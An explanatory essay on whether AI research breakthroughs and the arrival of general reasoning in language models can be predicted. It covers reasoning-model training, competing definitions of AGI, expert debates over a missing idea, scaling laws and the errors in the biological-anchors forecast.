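# Predicting AI research breakthroughs and the arrival of general reasoning in language models

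## What it means to predict a research breakthrough

Histories of artificial intelligence (AI) usually begin with a workshop at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. The year before, in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) had asked for money to bring ten people together for two months to find out how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought a carefully chosen group could make "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems in a single summer. They accepted that the computers of the day might be too small and slow, but thought the bigger obstacle was that nobody knew how to write programs that made full use of them.

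The summer did not go as planned. Fifty years later, McCarthy recalled in *The Dartmouth Workshop* that the Rockefeller Foundation had paid only half of what the organisers asked for, and that the participants came at different times and mostly kept to their own research. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon showed a program that worked through problems in logic, and AI came out of the summer as a recognised branch of science. McCarthy had hoped for a breakthrough toward human-level AI, but it did not come, and in 2006 he still thought it would take new ideas. The episode is weak evidence on whether a summer of joint work could have produced an advance, because the participants did little work together. But the proposers listed the abilities they wanted without explaining what discoveries would supply them, so their date rested mainly on confidence in the researchers.

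AI companies now do something similar with far more money. They assign researchers and computing power to a problem, try many things and keep what works. Can anyone predict what this research will produce, and in particular when language models will be able to reason about unfamiliar problems as well as people do?

### How a language model learns to reason

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a program called a neural network, which computes its output from billions of adjustable numbers rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. The first and broadest stage of training is pretraining. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next piece, then an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right piece more likely next time. This repeats across a large part of the text on the internet. Developers choose what the model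 practises, but they don't set out to teach it translation or summarising at this stage, and they find out afterwards what it can do. According to a University of New Mexico guide for lay readers, abilities such as these were implicit in the task of predicting text, which is part of why they are hard to explain.

A pretrained model continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Developers next train it on examples of good answers, and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for attempts that succeed. In the first chatbots, the rewards mostly reflected which answers people preferred. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes reasoning models as also receiving a large amount of training that rewards answers a computer can check.

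The Chinese company DeepSeek published a recipe for this in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers took a pretrained model and gave it problems with known answers. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem, according to *RL for LLMs*, lecture slides by Brown, an OpenAI researcher. A simple program graded each attempt on whether the final answer matched, whether any code ran, and whether the working followed the required format. Training then made the better attempts in each batch more likely and the worse ones less likely. The model had no human-written solutions to copy. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) recounts that it still began to check its own steps and to stop and reconsider, and that its answers grew longer as they became more accurate.

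Reasoning models add a way to improve answers by using more computation while answering, which researchers call test-time compute. In an interview with Sequoia Capital, the team behind o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, gave the example of a Sudoku puzzle, where a correct solution is hard to find but easy to recognise, so more time helps. Brown estimates that o1 worked for seconds, its successor o3 for minutes and OpenAI's mathematical-olympiad model for hours, and that set-ups in 2026 run for days or weeks. McCarthy and colleagues had already described this kind of problem in 1955. They wrote that if a machine can test a proposed answer, one method is to try all possible answers in order, but that this is inefficient. Reinforcement learning teaches the model to try sensible answers first.

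### Two senses of general reasoning

*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, an essay from mid-2024, defines general reasoning as the ability to think carefully, step by step, in novel situations. The requirement of novelty makes this ability hard to test, because a model trained on most of what people have written has seen something similar to almost every ordinary problem and may be remembering rather than reasoning. Most of the debate about this uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for an AI with the breadth of human ability.

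The looser sense depends on how well a system solves hard problems in many fields. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), Chen, Belkin and colleagues look for breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for depth, or strong performance within each. Johnson, who wrote about their article for the University of California, describes three tiers of evidence, from lowest to highest: adequate conversation; olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields; and revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few humans ever make. The four professors hold that language models have reached the lower two tiers and that this is enough. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues use a different standard, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which they score from 0 to 100% with the kinds of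 test that psychologists use on people.

François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, sets a stricter standard. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that skill is only the product of intelligence, because developers can produce skill at any task they know about beforehand by building in knowledge of the task or supplying unlimited practice. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and limited experience into new skills. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, sets the standard for AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By this measure, if two players both finish an unfamiliar game, the one who worked out the rules in thirty moves is more intelligent than the one who needed three thousand and may just have tried everything.

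The foundation believes that models have gained skill on its earlier puzzles in this way, whether or not their developers intended it. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked. While testing Google's Gemini 3, the foundation saw the model use the same number-to-colour mapping as the ARC files, although the prompt had mentioned neither the test nor the mapping.

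The date of arrival depends on which of the two senses is used. Chen and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AGI had already arrived. That September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of the newly released GPT-6 Astra, "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. Neither gave a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted. The same month, ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model had needed fewer moves than the median human on nearly all levels of the test. ARC Prize still declined to call it AGI, because the games have fixed rules and closed goals and the real world does not. A forecast of September 2026 would therefore have been too late according to Chen and colleagues, about right according to Brockman, and too early according to ARC Prize.

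Both senses have problems. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains that a definition based on performance can be so loose that existing systems meet it trivially, while one based on skill acquisition can be so narrow that it measures aptitude for a single class of puzzle. Chollet also acknowledges in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that generality comes in degrees and that human intelligence is specialised, since people navigate easily in two dimensions but not in four. "Arrival" therefore always means crossing a threshold that someone has chosen. A reasonable threshold is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems across domains, including problems unlike anything in the training data. This is closer to Chollet's sense, though it doesn't specify how efficient the solver must be.

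### Research by trial and error

Researchers have little theory for predicting which change will improve a model, so they run experiments. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, says in Johnson's article, "we do not understand why we were successful."

A researcher might start with the idea of putting harder material later in the training text. The researcher trains a small model with this change, perhaps at a thousandth of the cost of a full one, and a second small model, the baseline, in the usual order with the same data and computing power. If the new model does no better than the baseline, the researcher usually drops the idea. If it does better, the gain may still be luck, so the researcher repeats the comparison from different random starting points. The researcher then tests the idea in larger runs, because some gains shrink or vanish as models grow. An idea that passes these tests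 may go into a flagship model, where it has to work alongside many other changes.

Many research ideas fail, and outsiders rarely hear of them. At a meeting for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, Marvin Minsky complained that too many people in AI publish only their successes. Some failures are public, though. In 2023 many people expected AutoGPT and BabyAGI, programs that put a language model in a loop of planning and acting, to yield effective AI agents. A year later, *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* described the results as underwhelming. Other ideas work only up to a point. Google's Minerva model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 33.6% to 50.3% when it answered each problem many times and took the most common answer, but Brown notes that the benefit of this kind of voting levels off before 100 attempts.

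A successful method often has new faults that need fixing. DeepSeek's first attempt at a reasoning model, R1-Zero, solved problems well, but its written reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, chiefly English and Chinese. For the next version, R1, the team collected thousands of examples of readable reasoning to train on and ran reinforcement learning again, rewarding consistent language as well as correct answers. They then selected good outputs for another round of training on examples, which included writing as well as reasoning tasks, and finished with more reinforcement learning to make the model helpful and harmless. Much of this recipe was a response to faults the team saw in R1-Zero's output.

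### Four targets of prediction

Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its steps, was new in 2022. Someone who wanted to forecast at the end of that year how well language models would reason could have asked at least four different questions.

One question was how much accuracy would rise if a model answered each problem fifty times instead of ten. Questions like this, about how much a known method will improve results, are the easiest to answer because a researcher can measure the effect at small scale, fit a curve and extend it. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates performance to computation, data or model size. The curve may bend, as it did for voting, but the method already exists and anyone can measure its effect.

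The forecaster could also have asked how well the best model would do at competition mathematics in 2025. This question is about the overall pace of progress, so the forecaster could predict the answer without knowing which methods would bring the gains, as long as the gains taken together followed some pattern. Insurers similarly forecast the number of house fires in a city without knowing which houses will burn.

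Predicting which idea will work is harder, and in computer poker a whole field focused on the wrong approach for a while. Brown recalls that the yearly contest between poker programs had become a competition to build bigger models. In 2015, a Carnegie Mellon University team that included Brown played its program against four leading professionals over 80,000 hands and clearly lost. Before the 2017 match, which its program won, the team added planning, which meant the program did new computation during play. Someone could have accurately forecast the gains from bigger poker models without foreseeing that the team would turn to planning.

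A research breakthrough, as meant here, is a discovery that opens a new way of improving models. The transformer, the 2017 network design on which modern language models rest, was one, and OpenAI's o1 was another. *Learning to reason with LLMs* described o1 in September 2024, publicly showing that reinforcement learning can train a language model to reason at length. To predict that date in 2022, a forecaster would have needed to know that the approach would work, who would pursue it and how long the failed attempts would take.

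Predicting the overall pace of progress is different from predicting the date of a particular discovery, though people often confuse the two. Progress can be steady even when every discovery behind it is a surprise, because when one line of work stalls, another may succeed. But if an ability depends on a single discovery with no substitute, a forecast for the ability is only as reliable as the forecast for that discovery.

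Progress on general reasoning may depend on particular discoveries whose dates nobody can predict. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* makes a conditional version of this claim. If language models cannot reason generally, and neither greater scale nor added tools make up for it, then dangerous AGI is "at least one significant breakthrough away", and extending straight lines on graphs will mislead. Later events do not clearly show whether such a breakthrough was needed. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation argues that ever larger pretraining did not solve its first puzzles and that reasoning at the time of answering was the key innovation, which fits the idea that a discovery had been missing. Yet OpenAI announced o1 within months of the essay, whose author then added a note that results from an early version should shift opinion significantly toward language models being capable of general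 reasoning. Whether a breakthrough is still missing depends partly on the definition of general reasoning. By Chen and colleagues' definition, no breakthrough is missing, while ARC Prize is still working out how to test for open-ended innovation.

Some people argue that nobody can date a discovery without already knowing most of what it consists of. Others argue that progress has been regular enough to extrapolate, whatever discoveries produce it. A third group argues that discoveries come at a rate that rises with the effort people put in, so forecasters can estimate the odds of a discovery in a given period but not its date.

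## The view that missing discoveries cannot be dated

On this view, general reasoning needs an idea that nobody has yet, and nobody can tell how far away an idea is without knowing what it is. So nobody can justify a confident forecast that general reasoning is either near or far away.

Hardly anyone holds this argument without qualification. The people who argue hardest for the first two steps usually still give a range of dates, which is hard to reconcile with the third.

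### Is an idea missing?

The best-known argument that something is missing comes from Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the research company Safe Superintelligence. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that AI went through an age of research from about 2012 to 2020, when people tried one thing after another, and then an age of scaling until about 2025. Scaling was a low-risk investment for companies because they knew that a larger network with more data and computing power would give a better model. But the supply of text is finite, and Sutskever doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do. So he thinks the field is back to research, "just with big computers".

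Sutskever's main evidence is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that what they learn on one task carries over poorly to others. He asked Patel to imagine one student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Both men expected the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are a more extreme version of the first student, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and then generate more.

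Sutskever accepts that people learn to see and move quickly because evolution gave them a head start. But people also learn mathematics and programming reliably, and those are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He concludes that people have a better method of learning, and that a machine could in principle use it. He expects current methods to "go some distance and then peter out".

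Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain's algorithms might carry over to AI, reaches a similar conclusion in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He argues that the human cortex is more or less one learning algorithm in a hundred million repeating units. The genome that specifies the brain is small, and humans invented farming, science and computers without any change to this design. Byrnes infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that neuroscientists have not yet worked out and language models lack. He says he won't argue in the essay for his belief that language models will never have this core.

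*≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3* (Harth, 2025) is more specific about what is missing. It divides thinking between a thought generator, which produces the ideas that pop into a person's head, and a thought assessor, which judges them deliberately. Someone who mulls over a plan and slowly sees that it is worse than it first seemed is using the assessor. Harth thinks language models have an excellent generator but no dedicated assessor. This hardly matters for questions a model can answer in one go, but it matters a lot when each step depends on the one before, because one bad step spoils everything after it.

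Harth illustrates this with a puzzle. The solver has to number seven cards in a circle so that four adjacent cards each have two neighbours that match each other, and the other three do not (0-1-0-1-0-1-2 works). In April 2023 GPT-4 immediately guessed wrong. After an update that June it wrote out its reasoning but was still usually wrong. By early 2025 DeepSeek's R1 could solve the puzzle by checking its conclusions and going back when they failed. Harth counts this as real progress, but he estimated that models of the time could manage about four dependent steps, a number he admits he made up, while serious research takes hundreds or thousands. He also expected them to struggle most where nobody can easily check the answer and where the work requires a new concept. His example of such a concept is dietary fibre, a category that lets nutritionists reason about many different molecules at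 once.

The human brain shows that a more efficient way of learning exists, but it is much weaker evidence that a machine needs that way of learning to solve unfamiliar problems. A less efficient learner with vastly more practice might solve them too. For example, in Harth's own account, the labs improved sequential reasoning by training the generator to write out its steps and check them, without building a separate assessor. Models have since helped to prove famous open conjectures in mathematics, which takes far more than four steps, though mathematics is a field where a computer can check the work.

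The inefficiency may not be permanent either. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, AI safety researcher Abram Demski says he used to think that language models' need for so much data pointed to a fundamental flaw. He changed his mind after reading about the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train models on about as much language as a person learns from. With some design changes and repeated passes over the same text, these models reached roughly the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. That level is modest, and the result concerns language rather than research, but it shows that ordinary engineering can close some of the gap.

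Past claims about what language models could never do have also held up badly. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2025) recalls that around 2021 he was fairly sure a model trained to predict the next word could not stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs. He compares the usual argument for such limits to the argument that towers and hot air balloons can get closer to the moon, but only a rocket can reach it. Physics explains why towers and balloons fail, but nobody has found a comparable law for language models. Carlini asks sceptics to commit now to what a model would have to do to change their minds. He still suspects that something fundamental will get in the way, but says he has "no earthly idea" what.

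General reasoning may not need a missing idea, and if it does, someone may already have it. Sutskever told Patel that he has many opinions about why people learn so well but cannot discuss them, and that his company had made good progress over the previous year. If he is right, it is mainly outsiders who don't know how far off general reasoning is, and they have no way to check.

### Can anyone measure the distance?

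Benson-Tilsen thinks there is a gap in the common inference that, because models keep succeeding at new tasks, they will soon succeed at the remaining ones. He thinks a strong mind needs a whole collection of algorithmic ideas, which evolution found through an enormous search and of which people have found few. He grants that models do many new things, but at the time of the debate he and Demski agreed that models did much worse on truly novel ones. To predict success on novel tasks within a few years, one has to assume something extra, for instance that the successes have been growing steadily more creative and will go on doing so. Benson-Tilsen asks, "WHAT JUSTIFIES THIS INDUCTION??" and adds that "obviously" is not an answer.

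The objection depends on a distinction between copying an idea and working it out. Benson-Tilsen says children mostly work out for themselves what a chair is, then attach the word to it. He thinks language models don't learn this way. If he is right, a model could learn a thousand more tasks from what people have written about them without giving any evidence of how soon a machine will form its own concepts.

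Demski first argued that GPT-1 wrote like an elementary-school pupil in 2018 and GPT-4 like an undergraduate in 2023, and that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped around human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that it would be no coincidence, because the models learn from human-written text. Demski accepted that this defeated the argument as he had put it.

Demski also extrapolates from researchers' record of getting round obstacles, which seems a sounder basis than a list of tasks. A model that only imitates text is limited by what people can write. In 2022 OpenAI added training on human preferences, which raised the limit to what people can recognise as good. In 2024 it added training on problems with checkable answers, which raised the limit again because human judgement no longer set it. Each change came when the old method was nearing its limit. But there were only two, and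 both were additions to a pretrained language model, so they are weak evidence of how long it takes to find a different kind of idea.

A listener to the debate compared Demski's position to whack-a-mole, in which he could answer each shortcoming that Benson-Tilsen named but should expect others that nobody had named yet. Demski replied that researchers who fail to improve a model can try again without limit, and that they needn't fix every shortcoming themselves if models become good enough at AI research to take over. Unlimited retries are a good reason to expect success eventually, but they don't show how many shortcomings remain.

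Byrnes has a more radical reason to distrust visible progress. In *Foom & Doom 1* he expects the decisive algorithm to come from a small group working on something other than language models. He guesses that training it might take one consumer graphics card rather than a data centre. He thinks that once it did anything impressive, another 0 to 30 person-years of work would turn it into superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people in essentially every field, within two years. Before then it would look like an obscure academic specialty, less useful than existing chatbots, so benchmarks and company revenues would not track its progress.

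One objection is that somebody should have found such an algorithm by now if it existed. Byrnes concedes that very profitable inventions rarely go undiscovered for years, though wheeled suitcases did. He points out that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, was still unproven in 2025 despite a million-dollar prize, and that this did not mean the proof had to be long or intricate. He notes that many proofs look elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to find. This makes it plausible that a simple idea could stay hidden for decades, but it is not evidence that one exists.

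Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote the most detailed reply to Byrnes in the comments under the essay. He expects any new method to exist in a weaker form first. That form would probably need a huge cluster of chips, and it would automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers might also combine the method with language models, in which case it would appear as a change in existing trends rather than suddenly. He argues that a method with a simple core can still take a long time to find, because a 30-page guide could convey the core of modern language models and those took many years to develop.

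Byrnes answered that a half-finished version would do nothing that language models could not already do, so nobody would pay attention to it. Two other commenters discussed whether half a brain algorithm would be useful. One reasoned that evolution works by small improvements, so each part must have been useful when it appeared. The other pointed out that engineers developed the steam engine from cruder machines that worked, but a person who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in. Whether a partial version would be useful therefore depends largely on whether researchers invent the new algorithm gradually or copy it from the brain. Byrnes expects them to borrow heavily from neuroscience, while Greenblatt thinks a brain-like design is less than 50% likely even if language models fall short.

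Greenblatt also estimates the odds of a discovery without knowing what it will be. He thinks cheap computation makes discoveries more likely because researchers can run more experiments at the relevant scale. He roughly estimates that the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 five years later. If general intelligence becomes discoverable once many researchers can afford runs of that size, the next few years are unusually promising. Another commenter asked why the benchmark should be a single lifetime instead of all of evolution, which had far more data. Greenblatt replied that both deserve some weight.

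Sutskever told Patel in an interview that researchers in the 1990s had good ideas but computers too small to prove them, so he agrees that a lack of computing power once held discovery back. He thinks the field has passed that point. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, used two graphics chips, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. Patel objected that people only recognised the transformer's importance after testing it at larger and larger scales, and asked how a small company would tell the next transformer from fifty other ideas. Falling computing costs are of little help in predicting when the missing idea will come if Sutskever is right, but of some help if Patel is, because they let researchers give more ideas a fair test.

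Readers of Harth's post had a simpler objection. One could not see why companies that had identified the missing piece would put their best people on it and still fail. Another expected them to hire many researchers in every relevant field, from mathematics to neurobiology, even if most of the money was wasted. Harth asked in reply how anyone would estimate the time needed, and from which year they would start counting. AI research began in 1956 and the transformer came 61 years later, so on that basis a thought assessor might take another 61. He didn't believe this figure, but he also saw no reason to start counting from 2019, when AI began to look general.

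Harth is right that the starting year is arbitrary. If one counts from 2012 instead of 1956, the transformer took five years instead of 61. But as his critics noted, counting effort instead of years removes some of the arbitrariness, because a year of research in 2025 involved vastly more people and money than a year of research in 1956. It is still unknown how much effort the missing idea needs, and naming a gap doesn't settle that. "Models assess their thoughts badly" describes a symptom, and a lab that hires a thousand people to fix it still has to find out what to build.

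Experts in other fields have badly misjudged how far away a breakthrough was. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, argued that important technologies often still seem decades away five years before they arrive, even to the scientists closest to them. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, but he oversaw the first one in 1942.

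Yudkowsky picked these cases because the forecasts failed, so they cannot show how often experts err in this direction. When the essay came out, a reader on the website MetaFilter objected that AI had the opposite problem, because people had been saying it was ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive. The Dartmouth proposal is an example of such optimism. Fermi may not have made a mistake, since a person who gives ten different things a 10% chance should expect one of them to happen. The examples do support a narrower claim, that experts' sense of something being far off is poor evidence that it is.

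### Late dates need evidence too

People tend to use the missing-idea argument to defend a late date, but predicting "not for thirty years" requires knowing how far away the missing idea is just as much as predicting "within three" does. One commenter on Byrnes's essay called it a "big sigh of relief" that language models might not be enough, since neuroscience is an old field and has not found the brain's core algorithm. Greenblatt replied that he would still put about 20% on artificial general intelligence within a decade if progress on language models fizzled out.

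Benson-Tilsen claims only that general intelligence is not extremely likely within ten years. He makes the point because he thinks people who work on AI risk neglect plans that would take longer to produce results. The others give timelines. Sutskever expects a system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years, which from late 2025 means 2030 to 2045. Byrnes says "probably 5 to 25 years" and then "who knows". Harth's best guess was above ten years and perhaps 15, but he allowed that sequential reasoning might be a single trick, and that models could then go from four steps to a thousand in two years.

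Sutskever did not explain how he arrived at his numbers. Byrnes defends the early end of his range by noting that language models went from not existing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, and the late end by saying that 2050 is too close to rule out. He doubts that anyone will succeed in under five years because of his own view of where researchers are and how fast they are moving. That is an estimate of how much work remains, the kind of judgement that Wilbur Wright got wrong. Ranges this wide are reasonable as statements of ignorance, but they mislead readers who take "at least five years" as a finding.

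Demski's experience suggests that the evidence does little to settle when superintelligence will arrive. He reports that his median date has been decades away after talking with Benson-Tilsen and only years away after talking with people who expect it soon, although he knew much the same facts each time.

Carlini draws the mildest conclusion, which is probably the easiest to defend. Writing in March 2025, he said he would not be surprised if language models outdid human experts at most economically useful mental work within three to five years, or if five years brought only cheaper and somewhat better versions of what already existed. He expected something in between. He cites the American space programme as a warning against confident optimism. Its share of the federal budget grew about fortyfold in the seven years after 1958, and an intelligent observer in the 1960s could have expected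 a moon base. Within about five years the share had halved, and it never recovered. But he is also unsure that the optimists carry the burden of proof. He suggests that once a trend has held while scale grew a millionfold, perhaps those who expect it to break in the next thousandfold should explain why.

People who rely on trends also allow for a discovery they cannot date. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt used the growing length of the tasks that AI could complete to estimate when AI would fully automate AI research. He thought the steadiness of the trend justified raising the odds of this happening by 2033, though other evidence from 2025 outweighed it. The trend was too slow for full automation before 2028, and most of the ways he could still see that happening involved a large breakthrough that would depart from the trend.

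## The view that progress can be extrapolated

Greenblatt estimated a date from a trend without naming the discoveries that would continue it. Defenders of this approach accept that progress will need new ideas. They think researchers usually find one when an old method stops producing gains, so the past trend already reflects how often this happens.

### What labs would do if scaling stalled

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Scott Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that language models will never become AGI, and asks how much of the existing technology a successor would have to replace. He expects AGI to use neural networks, because the brain is one, and probably deep learning too. Most of the critics he discusses think the field went wrong at the transformer, which is only nine years old, so a successor could keep most of what came before the transformer.

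Alexander's main argument is that a leading lab has little reason to gamble on a different method while language models keep improving with scale. If scaling stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while the labs try the proposals they already have until one works, and then he expects scaling to resume from where it stopped. He thinks labs could exploit the new method quickly, because most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into building up scale, which they now have. He also uses a rule of thumb based on the age of past discoveries to argue that even another idea as big as the transformer is probably not far off.

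Reasoning models are the best recent example in his favour. Researchers already had the basic idea of rewarding a model for correct chains of reasoning, but it worked poorly before 2023 because early models made so many mistakes that they seldom reached a right answer. By 2024, when progress in ordinary chatbots seemed to be slowing, scale had made pretrained models reliable enough for the method to work well.

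This is only one case, and it fits Alexander's prediction imperfectly. He expects progress after a stall to continue at the old rate, but progress on long software tasks sped up after reasoning models arrived. He also assumes that a good enough proposal already exists, which Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen doubt. A lab can try fifty proposals in a few months and still be stuck if the right one is not among them.

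### Legg's forecast from computing power

In 2009, long before anyone had built a large language model, Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI lab DeepMind, forecast a date near 2028. Aigazine describes his forecast as a probability curve that peaks in the mid-2020s. The date near 2028 is the curve's expected value, which is later than the peak because the curve has a long tail of late dates.

Legg explained his reasoning in a 2023 interview with Patel. Around 2001 he read Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which persuaded him that computing power and the world's supply of data would both grow exponentially for decades. He reasoned that an algorithm that could use them would become more valuable every year, so more people would look for one. His prediction that they would probably succeed did not depend on knowing what the algorithm would be.

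Legg has since distinguished minimal AGI from full AGI. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, and Legg gave it a 50% chance by 2028. Full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories and symphonies, and he expects it three to six years after minimal AGI. On November 25, 2026, he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*.

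Legg was right that computing power and data would keep growing and that people would find algorithms to use them, and he said so when neural networks were still unfashionable. His date is harder to judge because it depends on what he meant by "human-level" in 2009. If he meant what he now calls full AGI, his current estimates imply the early 2030s, a few years later than he first thought. His argument also gives a reason to expect that someone will find a scalable algorithm, but not a way to tell how many such algorithms general reasoning needs.

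### Scaling laws

Extrapolation works best in pretraining. Researchers measure a model's error there by its loss, which is low when the model gave a high probability to the text that actually came next. A common scaling law for loss is:

loss = a·C^(−b) + c

C is the computation used in training, counted in arithmetic operations. The last term, c, is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation, since nobody can predict every next word. The rest, a·C^(−b), is the part that more computation can remove. The number a sets how large that part is, and b sets how fast it shrinks.

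If b is 0.05, ten times more computation leaves 89% of the removable loss, because 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. Halving the removable loss takes about a million times more computation. The returns are small but regular. If a researcher subtracts c from the loss and plots the result against C on logarithmic axes, the points fall on a straight line. The researcher can therefore fit the line to models trained with little computation and extend it to one trained with much more.

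The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a formula to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of its computation. The company made the prediction shortly after the main training run began, without using partial results, and the actual loss was very close to it. OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, using models with at most a thousandth of the computation. But the company said that some abilities remained hard to predict. On one test of judgement, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the pattern.

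The formula holds for one method at a time. A different network design or a better mix of data has its own a, b and c, and nobody could have predicted what the transformer could do from a curve fitted to the networks of 2016. A company's successive models include such changes, so their loss need not follow a single curve. At OpenAI, it has fallen much faster since early 2026 than before.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning had no comparable published formula when o1 appeared. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri et al., 2025) proposes one, based on experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. It uses an S-shaped curve instead of the pretraining formula because it measures performance as the share of test problems a model solves, which cannot exceed 100%. The curve has three main parameters: the ceiling that performance approaches, the steepness of the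 climb, and the amount of computation at which the model has made half its eventual gain.

The team settled on a stable training recipe, fitted the curve to the earlier part of a long run, and correctly predicted the rest, up to 100,000 chip-hours. They also found that recipes have different ceilings, and that one that does better early in training can end up worse than another. A researcher who chooses between recipes using short runs may therefore choose the wrong one. Many of the details that engineers argue over changed how quickly a run approached its ceiling but hardly changed the ceiling.

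This supports the idea that a method's returns become predictable once the method exists, but the method must first be stable, which took further research after the original discovery. Good forecasts also vary greatly in how far they extend. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss across a ten-thousandfold gap in computation, whereas Khatri and colleagues' longest forecast extended to roughly twice the computation they had already used. The second kind of forecast would be much less help to someone deciding whether to spend a hundred times more on reinforcement learning.

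### Loss is easier to predict than skill

A steady fall in loss does not always bring a steady rise in the abilities people care about. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model must get all of them right. A model that gets each step right half the time finishes the task about once in a thousand attempts, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes about one time in three. Someone who measures only finished tasks would see an ability appear where there was almost none, even though accuracy on each step has less than doubled.

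In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined published results for 46 tasks to see how often performance follows a simple law, improving predictably as pretraining loss falls. It did so in 39% of cases. On other tasks the results were too noisy to show a trend, or performance got worse, changed direction or jumped suddenly. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment, such as using different text to measure the loss, could also change the trend.

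Average ability may still be predictable despite these results, because errors on separate tasks can partly cancel. But general reasoning requires success on unfamiliar problems, and a forecaster cannot assume that the next problem belongs to the 39%.

### One wrong number in the biological-anchors forecast

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, tried to predict the date of AGI from trends in computation. She first estimated how much computation training such a system would take. Nobody knew, so she averaged several guesses, most of them from biology, which gave the "biological anchors" report its name. One was the computation a human brain performs. Another was the computation of every animal brain in evolutionary history, about 10^45 operations, compared with roughly 10^23 for training GPT-3. She then estimated how fast developers would close the gap.

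For this second step, Cotra used effective computation, which counts better methods as if they were extra chips. If a lab doubles its chips and halves the computation its methods need for the same result, its effective computation grows fourfold. Her central estimate for the arrival of AGI was in the 2050s.

Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) finds that most of the model held up. Cotra foresaw the huge growth in spending on data centres and came close on the falling price of computation. The forecast went wrong because she underestimated algorithmic progress. She assumed that better methods would make computation about 30% more productive each year, but the actual increase was about 200%, a tripling every year, according to data from the research group Epoch AI that John Crox used in a 2025 review of a later version of the model.

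With some smaller errors in the same direction, this meant that effective computation grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the predicted 3.6-fold. A trillionfold gap takes about 22 years to close at 3.6-fold a year and about 12 years at 10.7-fold. When Crox put the newer numbers into the later version of the model, its estimate moved from 2043 to 2030.

Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She relied chiefly on a study by Hernandez and Brown of six image-recognition programs from 2012 to 2019. They found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 program, halved about every 16 months, a gain of nearly 70% a year. Cotra lowered this rate because researchers had worked directly on that one narrow test, and she expected slower progress on a system with many abilities. Later research found that measured progress can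 differ about tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task, on which researchers had already made the simplest improvements. Even without her adjustment, the estimate would have been far too low.

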